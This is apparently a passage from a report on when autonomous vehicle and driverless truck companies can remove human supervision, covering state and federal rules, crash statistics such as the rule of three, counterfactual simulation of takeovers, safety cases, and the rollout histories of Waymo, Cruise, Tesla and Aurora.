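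Shi and colleagues also describe a proposed third category, *remote intervention*, which covers actions such as starting a safe stop or switching the system off, but not steering the vehicle or advising its software. This category fits a chase crew with a stop button better than either of California's categories. If regulators adopted it, they could set training and equipment rules for stop controls without treating everyone who holds one as a driver.

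The working group divides remote driving into two kinds. In *continuous* remote driving, a person drives the whole trip and no automated driving system is active. In *event-based* remote driving, the system signals a person to take over for a short stretch and then resumes driving by itself. Vay's deliveries of empty rental cars are close to the continuous kind, while Tesla's low-speed recoveries are event-based.

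Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, but that permission does not settle what the law requires when software drives and a remote operator only watches. A company that wants to start with remote drivers and automate later should check the rules for both arrangements before committing to this approach.

### Arizona, Texas and Nevada

Arizona requires much less than California. Before running a vehicle without a human driver, a company must file the two documents listed in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*. One is a plan for how police should deal with the vehicle. The other is a written statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law, will reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails, and meets applicable federal standards and the state's registration and insurance rules.

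Arizona lists no minimum mileage and no required stage with a safety driver, so it relies heavily on the company's own judgment that its system is ready. If a company does not file the documents, the department can order it to stop. To carry paying passengers, a company may need a further permit, such as the ride-hailing permit that Tesla received on November 17, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Gets Approved to Offer Ride-Hailing Service in Arizona*, 2025).

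A chase vehicle does not appear to change what a company must file in Arizona, because the requirement applies when no human driver is operating the vehicle itself. But it can change the content of the police plan. Nuro told officers in 2018 to stop its R1 by pulling over the chase vehicle. A company with such a plan would have to rewrite it and retrain officers before sending its vehicles out alone.

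Texas has required driverless systems to qualify as SAE Level 4 or 5 since September 2025. An SAE level doesn't depend on who is watching the vehicle, so a chase car shouldn't change whether it qualifies. A Texas vehicle's legal status is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone is supervising it.

Nevada has different requirements for testing and paid service. To test, a company must register with the state's motor vehicle department, show $5 million of insurance and report incidents within 10 days, according to Garcia on the electric-vehicle site EVMagz. To carry paying passengers, it needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority.

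Nevada's widely reported limit of 10 Tesla robotaxis lasted less than a month. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) confirms that Tesla asked for up to 5,000 vehicles in its first 12 months. According to The Next Web's *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxis and Nevada granted 10*, an interim order on July 27 allowed 10, confined them to the Las Vegas Strip corridor and barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. Fortune (2026) was still reporting the cap of 10 on August 19.

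The next day, the regulator voted unanimously to approve Tesla's full 5,000 vehicles. It also allowed Waymo and a third company, Aviari, to run up to 1,000 each (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). The 5,000 is a first-year maximum, and Tesla had to meet further conditions before receiving the permit. EVWire reported that the approval replaced the interim order, and quoted a Tesla engineer who said the company would be "extremely happy" to reach about 2,500.

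Road experience in Nevada can't explain such a large increase. Even if all ten cars had started on July 27 and driven 150 miles a day, they would have covered only 36,000 miles by August 20. Zoox's limit rose much more gradually, from 65 vehicles giving free rides in 2025 to 100 giving paid rides in July 2026. The regulator may have relied on Tesla's driving elsewhere, but the size of the permit alone is weak evidence that the cars are ready.

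The interim order also required "appropriate human supervision" under SAE standards. It did not specify who should supervise the car or from where, so a passenger-seat monitor, a chase crew or a remote supervisor might have satisfied it. The requirement is also an odd one for "fully autonomous" vehicles, which should not need a supervisor under SAE's definitions. The August announcement doesn't list human supervision among its requirements, though the orders themselves may include it. A regulator that wants somebody to watch a car should specify that person's position, controls and duty to intervene.

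### Where crash reports put the driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash reports include a field for the type of driver, which can show that someone was operating the vehicle remotely. Tesla filled in this field as remote for its Houston crash, but not for every crash in which a remote operator was in control.

Even when a company uses the code correctly, "remote" can mean a person in an office or in a chase car, and it does not show what that person could see. A crash may also look unsupervised if the company doesn't mention that a chase crew was nearby. For each crash, a useful record would list everyone who had a duty to intervene, where they were and what they did.

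California's DMV gets more information. Companies must send it the full content of the federal report for every reportable crash in the state, even if the federal government cancels its own reporting order. The DMV can also request the steering and braking commands that the automated driving system issued in the 30 seconds before a crash. If the car turned without a steering command from the system, a person was probably steering, whichever code the company chose.

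### Warning triangles for an empty truck

A rule written for human truck drivers has also affected who accompanies driverless trucks. According to Truck Driver News, when a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules require the driver to switch on the hazard lights immediately and put out warning devices within 10 minutes. The devices are usually three reflective triangles. One goes about 100 feet behind the truck and another about 100 feet ahead, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine.

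A truck with nobody aboard can't put out warning triangles, so a person has to reach it within 10 minutes. At 65 mph, a crew can cover about 11 miles in that time. A company would need about 11 crews spread along a 231-mile route like Bot Auto's run from Houston, even if each crew could leave instantly and reach a truck in either direction. For a single truck, one chase vehicle or one person in the cab is enough. So the rule gave companies a reason to keep people near their first trucks, even if nobody needed to supervise the driving.

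Aurora wanted to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead, which required exemptions from three federal rules that specify where warning devices go, limit which types are allowed, and require exterior lamps to burn steadily (Federal Register, 2024). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, refused the request in December 2024. Land Line quoted the agency's objection that the plan "lacks necessary monitoring controls".

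The agency changed course in stages:

- In October 2025, it allowed beacons for three months, with renewals unless Aurora broke the conditions or a safety problem appeared. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) contains the terms.
- Other companies with Level 4 trucks could use the waiver by notifying the agency, and Kodiak did so, according to Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension*.
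- In April 2026, the agency asked for public comments on a five-year exemption, in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026).
- In July, FMCSA issued another three-month waiver, which ran until October 9.
- By October 8, it had granted the five-year exemption for qualifying trucks, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*.

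The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents many American truckers, questioned whether the beacons are safe. But beacons can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk beside fast traffic to set them up. In a lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour, 100 could pass before a driver who used the full 10 minutes had put out the triangles.

But a triangle placed 100 feet behind the truck gives a driver approaching at 65 mph about one more second of warning than a beacon on the truck. That second matters most when the truck has stopped just past a crest or bend, which may hide the beacon until the driver is close.

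Beacons matter only when a truck has stopped, so the miles driven with them fitted don't show how well they work. A better test would count those stops and measure whether approaching drivers slowed down or changed lanes earlier for beacons than for triangles.

With the exemption, a company no longer needs a person nearby just to put out warning triangles, but it still needs someone to repair, tow or drive away a truck that can't continue. Companies may also get permanent rules to plan around. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation outlined plans for driverless-truck regulations and cross-state freight corridors, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

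## Deciding when supervision can be removed

A permit allows a company to remove its supervisors, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is ready to drive without them. Most of the company's road evidence comes from supervised miles. When a supervisor takes over to prevent a crash, the company doesn't get to see whether the software would have avoided it.

A crash-free record with supervisors doesn't show how safe the software would be alone, because takeovers may have prevented crashes. Suppose a test fleet drives 100,000 miles with 40 takeovers and no crashes. Without supervisors, the software might have coped all 40 times, or it might have crashed in ten of those cases, an average of one crash every 10,000 miles.

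Drivers themselves often can't tell whether they needed to take over. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) drew on interviews with people who used Tesla's driver-assistance software, and some of their takeovers may have been unnecessary. One driver thought the car would have corrected itself before a head-on collision, but felt there was less than half a second to act and took over rather than wait to see. That was the right decision, but it left no way to know whether the car would have avoided the crash.

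### Replaying a takeover without the human

Engineers try to answer it with *counterfactual simulation*, which replays a takeover as if the human had done nothing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes the method that Waymo applied to 6.1 million miles its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel:

1. Engineers take the software version that was running at the time, give it the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and let it drive on for a few seconds in simulation.
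2. They compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. If the paths never overlap, they count no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded path with a modeled human response, such as braking after a realistic reaction time.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate how serious the contact would have been from its speed, its angle and what the car hit.

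The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, but the operator overrides it and keeps going, so the driver behind never has to brake. If a simulation lets the car slow down but replays that driver's original path, the driver hits the back of the car, a collision an attentive person would have avoided. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) still keeps the other vehicle on a fixed path, so its simulated crashes need to be checked for the same error.

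Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, one of them during a further 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. Simulations showed 27 more that would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, which more than doubled the total. Five of the eight most serious contacts, those severe enough to set off an airbag, happened only in simulation, so a count of real crashes would have missed them.

The results also show why a raw count of takeovers is a poor measure. In simulation, fewer than one in a thousand of Waymo's takeovers prevented a contact.

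One weakness of the method is that Waymo's models gave each road user a single response to a given situation, while real people vary. If 100 takeovers each carried a 3 percent chance of a crash, about three would have ended in a crash, but a simulation that always assumes a typical reaction could show none. Waymo suggested assigning probabilities to different responses, which would fix this but add complexity.

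The earlier a safety driver takes over, the harder it is to simulate what would have happened without the takeover. If the driver changes lanes ten seconds before a closure, the simulation has to model ten seconds of other people's behavior, and the recorded sensor data comes from the human's path, which moves further from the simulated one over time. Waymo's simulations also stopped at the first impact, so they left out anything that happened afterward, such as a car bouncing into a second lane.

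Finally, the company that wants to launch also builds the simulator. It can test the simulator by taking events in which nobody took over, hiding the ending, and checking whether the simulation reproduces what happened. An outsider should ask for the results of that test before trusting the replays.

### Whether miles with a chase car count

When a chase crew follows a vehicle, ready to stop it if necessary, the miles it drives are supervised but can still be useful evidence. If the crew never stopped the vehicle, the software drove much as it would have alone, and the company has no intervention to simulate. If the crew did stop it, the company has to simulate the event, as it would after a safety driver's takeover.

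The company must include in its total both the trips on which the crew intervened and those on which it did not. If it drops the trips with interventions and reports the rest as unsupervised, the record is clean only because the company removed the bad trips.

Records from chased trips can help estimate how often the software makes a driving error. Even when complete, they are much weaker evidence of how long a stopped vehicle will block a lane when no crew is nearby, or of how often other drivers will run into a driverless vehicle from behind, because the chase car was in the way. A company should therefore report chased miles separately.

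The distinction has little effect on Tesla's published totals, far less than how Tesla counted incidents. The earlier estimate of 7,500 miles with chase cars in January 2026 is only 2 percent of the 380,000 miles that Tesla reported in July.

### The rule of three

A fleet can have a fairly high crash rate and still drive a limited distance without a crash. If it averages *r* crashes per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*r* × *n*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *r* × *n* is about 3, so after *n* miles with no crash, the 95 percent upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

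In July 2026 Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported. By the statistical rule of three (380,000 ÷ 3), that is too few miles to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of one notable incident every 127,000 miles or so.

The true rate could be lower than that, since flawless software would produce the same record, but an ordinary driver might produce it too. Tesla reports one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers. A driver who crashed at that rate would have about a 19 percent chance of driving 380,000 miles without a collision.

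To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do at least as well, Tesla would need 687,000 clean miles. A single collision raises the requirement considerably:

| Collisions so far | Multiplier in place of 3 | Miles needed to match one per 229,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 687,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.09 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.44 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1.78 million |

On September 3 Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles. If the fleet had no collisions in those miles, the upper bound on its collision rate would be one per 333,000 miles, comfortably better than the human figure. With one collision, the fleet would narrowly miss the target. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, noted that Tesla had released neither detailed safety data nor a breakdown by city, so the announcement alone doesn't show which case applies.

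Federal crash reports suggest that neither does. Government documents listed at least 17 crashes by May, which Dow (2026) cited in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* to dispute the claim of "zero notable incidents". All 17 happened with a safety monitor aboard, so they do not refute it. But Motorhead later counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla's driverless cars had therefore had at least six reported crashes by the July statement, or one every 63,000 miles at best.

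Tesla may have considered those crashes too minor to be notable, or blamed other drivers for them. It could be right about each one. But to use the rule of three, the company has to define the event before it starts counting, and use the same definition for human drivers. "Notable" is not such a definition, so the 127,000-mile figure can't be compared directly with the 229,000.

The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant, but 620,000 of the million miles came in the last six weeks, as Tesla expanded. It further assumes that nobody chose when to stop counting. A company that publishes its total during a period without crashes, but not after a crash, will look safer than it is.

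Tesla's latest total is even harder to use. On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, wrote that it wasn't clear whether this included supervised driving. Tesla had about 2 million driverless miles at the end of September. If they had grown by 10 percent a week, the low end of the "double-digit" growth Tesla had reported, they would have reached only about 4.7 million by December 2, so the new total may well include supervised miles.

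### One crash every 57,000 miles

The best-known estimate of the crash rate for Tesla's monitored fleet is much worse than the human figure. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. The mileage is extrapolated from about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, and the crashes come from Tesla's federal reports through January 2026.

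Chance alone can't explain the gap. With 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, and even 105,000 is well short of 229,000.

Removing crashes caused by other drivers only from Tesla's count would make the comparison less fair, because human drivers also get hit by other people and those collisions presumably count in the 229,000-mile figure. Still, a common objection is that other drivers caused many of Tesla's crashes. One of the 14 was a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. In the fuller set of Austin crash descriptions, someone else ran into the Tesla in eight of the 15 crashes that did not involve a remote operator. If half of the 14 were like that, excluding them would lower Tesla's rate to about one crash per 114,000 miles.

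A better objection is that the two counts use different thresholds. Federal reports on robotaxis include contacts at 1 or 2 mph, which a human driver might never report. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* cites a federal estimate that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage are never reported to police. Gioino also used a figure of one crash per 500,000 miles for ordinary drivers, which made Tesla look eight times worse. If that figure relies on police reports and misses 60 percent of crashes, the true rate is closer to one crash per 200,000 miles.

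Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids much of this problem because both companies report to the same federal program. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted Waymo's reported crashes in four cities and estimated its mileage there from the company's published totals. 苏扬 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that Tesla's driverless cars had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometers, or about 2 million miles, by the end of September.

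| Fleet | Reported crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with monitors, to January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Tesla without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 |
| Waymo, June 2025 to April 2026 | 648 | 116 million | 179,000 |

By this count, Waymo also does worse than the human figure of 229,000, although Gioino credits it with 80 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The human figure almost certainly leaves out many small contacts that robotaxi companies have to report, so "four times worse than humans" is not a sound conclusion.

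Tesla's driverless cars appear to crash about twice as often as Waymo's. The mix of cities could explain some of this. The same study's figures imply one Waymo crash per 99,000 miles in Austin, not far from Tesla's rate. But the study split Waymo's mileage among cities according to their shares of its cumulative total, which understates mileage in cities where the service has grown recently. Waymo's published figures imply more than 4 million miles in Austin in the last quarter of 2025 alone. A more realistic Austin total would be above 10 million miles, or at least 135,000 miles per crash.

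Three of Tesla's 24 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. These crashes are weak evidence about the software, but anyone deciding whether to remove the monitors should count them, because remote driving is part of the service that replaces the monitors.

The improvement from 57,000 to 83,000 miles is also weak evidence that removing the monitors did no harm. Tesla changed its software, cities and vehicles over the same period, and both rates are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

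### What a safety case adds

Test mileage is most informative about frequent, minor crashes. None of Waymo's 47 real and simulated contacts in the Phoenix data reached the two highest of four severity classes. By the rule of three, a system that drives 6.1 million miles without such an event could still average one every 2 million miles. Americans have a fatal crash roughly once per 100 million miles, and showing that a system does no worse would take about 300 million miles without one. Companies can't drive that far before their first launch, so they need other evidence of what happens in rare emergencies.

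A safety case brings that evidence together as a set of claims, each of which needs its own proof.

Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* lists the five main claims of the company's safety case: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Road miles mostly support the claim that the vehicle is proficient. The fail-safe claim covers how it behaves when parts fail, which may hardly ever happen during ordinary testing.

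Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* explains how the company closes a claim in its safety case. Staff first define what evidence would be enough. Teams collect it, and separate reviewers check it against that definition and ask for more if it falls short. By the end of October 2024 Aurora had closed 97 percent of the safety case for its Dallas to Houston route, and it said it would not launch until it had closed the rest. Waiting was sensible because the last 3 percent may contain the hardest problems.

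Some of the evidence comes from staging rare events. *Prioritizing Safety* (Beuse, 2024) describes a driverless truck on a test track that stopped on the shoulder after a tire blowout. When a moving mannequin appeared from behind an obstruction, the truck changed lanes to avoid it. A fleet could drive for years on highways without meeting the situation in the second test, where another vehicle blocked the lane change and the truck braked to a stop.

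Aurora also simulated its system in place of the drivers who had started real fatal collisions on Interstate 45 in Texas, and found that none of the collisions would have happened. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the system would make mistakes that human drivers would not.

The nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests that Aurora's chief executive cited after the launch call for similar caution. That is about 270 tests per requirement, but a test can only check a requirement that somebody thought to write. TuSimple's truck swerved in Tucson because it obeyed an old command, and millions of tests would have missed that fault if none of them included one. It would be more useful to know how many tests failed, what Aurora changed as a result, and how often engineers still discover a missing requirement.

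Waymo has published more about how it makes the decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release:

| What the review covers | Waymo's criteria |
|---|---|
| Whether engineers built and checked the system properly | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| How the system is likely to drive | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; high-severity situations; road rules; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; impeded progress |
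| How the company handles known and new problems | Conservative severity estimates for bugs; risk management; field safety |

Two of these methods account for crashes that the software would have had if a supervisor had not stepped in. Predicted collision risk adds simulated collisions to real ones and compares the total with an adjusted human rate. Collision avoidance testing puts the software in conflicts that other people start and compares its performance with a reference, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Such a model is a stricter standard than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk or looking at a phone.

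"Impeded progress" covers improper stops, slow driving and vehicles that staff have to retrieve. A crash count would miss most of these problems, and they are harder to resolve when nobody is aboard to move the car.

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be. Waymo combines the twelve results by judgment, and no criterion formally outranks the others. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a fixed order instead. The tester first applies rules that the system must never break, and any failure ends the evaluation. A system that passes then goes on to tests that weigh likelihood against severity.

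A few kinds of failure should be enough to block a release on their own. A company shouldn't be able to offset driving past a loading school bus with a good record on lane changes. Waymo says single events have blocked a release in the past, but a written list of these failures would make that outcome depend less on who makes the decision.

A safety case is still the company's own argument. Aurora had already closed its safety case when PACCAR asked it to put a person in the driver's seat. PACCAR may have worried about something the case had missed, or it may have had reasons unrelated to the evidence. An outside reviewer with access to the case could have helped determine which.

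### A gate for removing supervision

A company can turn all this into a decision with five pieces of evidence:

1. **Targets that it wrote down before testing.** These should cover each severity of crash, blocked lanes and traffic violations. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN and EU rules both use human driving as the baseline, but that only the EU rule ties it to the system's own operating conditions. The EU approach is right, because a highway crash rate is no standard for city streets.
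2. **A complete count of real and simulated events.** The upper bound, and not just the average, should meet the target for minor crashes. Every takeover belongs in the count, whether a safety driver, a monitor or a chase crew intervened.
3. **Tests of severe hazards** that are too rare to measure on the road, including a short list that the system must pass outright.
4. **Proof that the vehicle notices its own failures.** Engineers should block sensors, freeze the computer and cut the data link on a closed course, then check that the vehicle stops safely without help.
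5. **A timed recovery drill**, in which staff reach and move a stopped vehicle without anyone who was already following it.

The person responsible for each item should sign for it, and a safety reviewer outside the launch team should sign to confirm that the evidence is sufficient. One named executive then approves the release. At Aurora, the accountable executive is the chief executive. At Waymo, the owners of each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. If another company builds the vehicle, it should also sign before the launch.

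Those who sign off should approve only a limited amount of driving. Waymo's board can cap a fleet's mileage, divide it among cities and release new software to a few cars at a time. A cap makes uncertainty about the collision rate tolerable because it limits how many collisions to expect. If the evidence only rules out rates worse than one minor collision per 229,000 miles, a first stage of 100,000 miles should produce fewer than one minor collision on average, even at that rate.

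The company should also decide in advance what would bring the supervisors back:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The software contributes to an injury, or fails to recognize a crash | Stop unsupervised driving on that version until engineers find and fix the cause |
| The vehicle breaks a rule on the must-pass list | Restore supervision wherever the same situation could arise |
| Collisions clearly exceed the target rate | Restore supervision while engineers review every event |
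| A vehicle fails to stop safely after a fault | Stop unsupervised driving on every vehicle with the same hardware |
| Stopped vehicles block lanes for longer than the target | Reduce the fleet until recovery crews can keep up |

For the third trigger, the company needs a threshold that separates a real problem from bad luck. Suppose the target is one collision per 229,000 miles. A fleet that exactly meets it has an 8 percent chance of three or more collisions in its first 229,000 miles, but only a 2 percent chance of four or more. Four is therefore a reasonable threshold for minor collisions, but the company should act after the first serious one.

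The manager on duty must be able to pull the cars off the road without collecting any signatures, but resuming unsupervised driving should require all the signatures again.

When the software, vehicle or roads change, the company has to decide again whether to remove supervision, because its earlier evidence came from a different combination of the three. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company repeats its analysis for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. The same software can carry different risks in two places that are both within its operating limits. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities that both fall within the system's rain limits but get different amounts of rain.

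If only miles driven on the current software version counted, mileage would be almost useless as evidence. A fleet that drives 300,000 miles a month and gets new software every month would never reach 687,000 miles on one version. The company can count miles from older versions only if it shows that the new version drives at least as well in the situations they encountered, which it can do by replaying earlier takeovers and near misses with the new software.

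Those replays can overstate how well a new version drives, because engineers use takeovers to improve the software. Waymo avoided this problem in its Phoenix analysis by simulating each takeover with the software that was running that day. A company that wants to test a newer version should set aside some takeovers that its engineers never see, and replay those before it signs off.

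## How companies have ordered the steps

A company that wants its vehicles to run alone has at least four conditions to change: who supervises them, who rides in them, which roads they use and what hours they run. The table lists the main steps six companies took. Vehicles listed as having "no employee aboard" may still have had remote staff.

| Date | Company and place | Supervision | Riders or cargo | Roads and hours |
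|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs | Employee in the back seat | No public riders | Surface streets |
| December 2018 | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs | Safety driver | Paying public | Surface streets |
| October 2020 | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs | No employee aboard | Paying public | Surface streets |
| March 2022 | Waymo, San Francisco | No supervisor aboard | Employees | Surface streets |
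| January 2024 | Waymo, Phoenix | No supervisor aboard | Employees | Freeways added |
| June 2024 | Waymo, San Francisco | No employee aboard | Anyone | Surface streets |
| November 2025 | Waymo, three regions | No employee aboard | Selected public riders | Freeways added |
| November 2026 | Waymo, all freeway markets | Specialist in the driver's seat | None | Freeways, for testing only |
| Late 2020 | Cruise, San Francisco | Monitor in the passenger seat | None | City streets at night |
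| Late 2021 | Cruise, San Francisco | No supervisor aboard | Employees | City streets at night |
| 2022 | Cruise, San Francisco | No employee aboard | Public, with fares from June | Part of the city at night |
| August 2023 | Cruise, San Francisco | No employee aboard | Paying public | Whole city, all hours |
| 2024 | Cruise, Phoenix, Dallas and Houston | Safety driver | None | City streets |
| June 2025 | Tesla, Austin | Monitor in the passenger seat | Invited riders | Slower surface streets |
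| September 2025 | Tesla, Austin | Monitor in the driver's seat on highways | Riders | Highways added |
| December 2025 | Tesla, Austin | Nobody aboard | None | Public roads |
| January 2026 | Tesla, Austin | Chase cars behind a few robotaxis, monitors in the rest | Paying public | Tesla's service area |
| April 2026 | Tesla, Dallas and Houston | No employee aboard | Public | Tesla's service areas |
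| July 2026 | Tesla, Miami | No employee aboard | Public | Tesla's service area |
| August 2026 | Tesla, Austin | No employee aboard on any logged ride | Public | Tesla's service area |
| Late 2024 | Kodiak, Permian Basin | Nobody aboard | Sand for oil wells | Private roads |
| April 2025 | Aurora, Dallas to Houston | Nobody, or an observer in the back | Paid freight | Public highway |
| May 2025 | Aurora, Dallas to Houston | Observer in the driver's seat | Paid freight | Public highway |
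| April 2026 | Bot Auto, Houston to Dallas area | Nobody aboard, several vehicles watching | One paid load | Public highway at night |
| July 2026 | Aurora, Dallas to Houston | Nobody in the driver's seat of new trucks | Paid freight | Public highway |
| September 2026 | Kodiak, Dallas to Houston | Safety observer aboard | Freight | Public highway |

### Waymo: employees first, then the public

Waymo began running cars with no one in the driver's seat three years before it opened those rides to the general public. It tested them first with employees and then with a small group of selected riders. Meanwhile, from December 2018, its paying passengers rode with a safety driver.

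Waymo also did less than regulators allowed. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported that the state's first permit to test without a driver covered day and night driving and highways with limits of 65 mph. In the same article, Waymo's executives said they would start on city streets in a limited territory and expand it as they gained experience.

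Employees make practical first passengers because they can describe a harsh stop in useful detail, and the company can train them for what to do if the car gets stuck. Carrying employees first doesn't make the car any safer for pedestrians and other drivers.

Outsiders can learn something from these steps even when a company publishes no data. In *Robotaxi Timeline*, Templeton, who once worked on Waymo's project, argues that a company's internal numbers must look good before it sends cars out without a safety driver, and even better before it lets in strangers who can post videos. Templeton therefore ranks companies by the steps they have taken. This method is reasonable when a company keeps a step going and expands it. A single trip is much weaker evidence, because the company can choose the route and the day.

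Waymo repeats the sequence faster in newer cities. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a process that starts on closed courses and continues with phased testing on public roads. In San Francisco, 27 months passed between the first employee rides without a supervisor and a service open to anyone. In Miami, about two months passed between employee rides and the first public rides, from November 2025 to January 2026.

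The shorter sequence makes sense for skills that carry over from city to city, such as yielding to pedestrians, but it is riskier for local hazards. In late May 2026, Electrek reported that Waymo had paused service in a few markets because its cars did not always detect flooded streets. Years of driving in Phoenix would have given the company little practice with flooding.

Regulators also partly determine how quickly companies move through the steps. The California DMV approved a larger Northern California area for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to a map published by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). But Waymo also needs the commission's approval to carry paying passengers. On August 14, 2026, the commission approved a Waymo filing on passenger service, more than six months after the company submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

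### Cruise: a fast expansion and a return to the start

Cruise took similar steps to Waymo, in a similar order, but faster. It went from having a person monitor the car from the passenger seat to giving employees rides with no supervisor in about a year, and opened rides to the public about three months later. At first it offered paid rides only at night, in part of San Francisco, and at no more than 30 mph. These limits meant lighter traffic and shorter stopping distances.

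In August 2023 California let Cruise charge fares at all hours across San Francisco. Cruise was also expanding its fleet and entering several other cities. About a week after the approval, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet in San Francisco.

On October 2, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, calling the cars unsafe for public operation and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service in every city within days.

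Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel, first in Phoenix and then in Dallas and Houston. It never resumed driverless rides for the public, because General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Templeton notes that Cruise was in the middle of a big expansion when it suspended operations. The expansion was only weakly linked to the crash. More cars and longer hours made a rare situation likely to occur sooner, but the software could have misjudged the impact just as badly on a quiet night in 2022.

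Cruise's expansion made its retreat more damaging. It had to stop everywhere because a car that may drag a pedestrian is unsafe on any street, whereas a company whose cars mishandle freeways can withdraw from freeways alone. The DMV had also lost trust in Cruise, which made a quick restart harder.

### Tesla: forward, back and forward again in Austin

Tesla admitted the public much earlier in its sequence of steps. Riders used the Austin service with monitors aboard for seven months before any rode without one. The stage with completely empty cars was short. Bloomberg Government reported that Musk announced those tests in December 2025, at most about seven weeks before the first public rides without monitors on January 22, 2026.

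Tesla had already made one trip with nobody aboard in June 2025, when a Model Y drove itself 15 miles from the factory to a customer's home, partly on highways. A single trip is little evidence of readiness, and Tesla had not repeated the delivery seven months later, according to Electrek's *Tesla's 'unsupervised' Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026).

The January rides without a monitor also seemed to stop. An ice storm that began in Austin on January 24 interrupted the service for two days. After it resumed, David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, took 42 rides looking for a car without a monitor and didn't find one. Electrek called the announcement a marketing stunt timed for Tesla's earnings report.

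Moss's 42 rides, none of them unmonitored, don't rule out a small number of unmonitored cars. If the app assigned cars at random, the rule of three puts the share of unmonitored rides below about 7 percent, which still allows for three such cars in a fleet of roughly 50. Elluswamy had promised only "a few unsupervised vehicles", so Moss could easily have missed them.

Other evidence makes a real cutback more likely. About eight months after the service launched, Electrek reported that unsupervised rides had disappeared from the Robotaxi Tracker, the crowdsourced project that logs them. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported that the tracker had logged at most eight unsupervised cars in Austin, at least four of which had gone unseen for 30 days. Tesla probably reduced unmonitored driving to very little and may have stopped it for a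 time. It put monitors back without explaining why.

The number of cars without monitors then grew unevenly. In late May Carscoops counted 20 in use over the previous week, with 14 in Austin and three each in Dallas and Houston. Electrek described this as a fall from 25, though part of the decline may come from a change in counting, because the 25 included every car the tracker had ever recorded, not just those recently active.

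### When did the last Austin monitor leave?

Reports point to different dates between June and September 2026.

The June date comes from Tesla's announcement of unsupervised service across the Austin metro area, which RTTNews covered in *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin* and S&P Global AutoTechInsight covered in *Tesla launches unsupervised robo-taxi operations across Austin metro area in Texas*. The announcement describes where cars without monitors could go. Tesla could have sent a few such cars across the whole area while keeping monitors in the rest of its cars.

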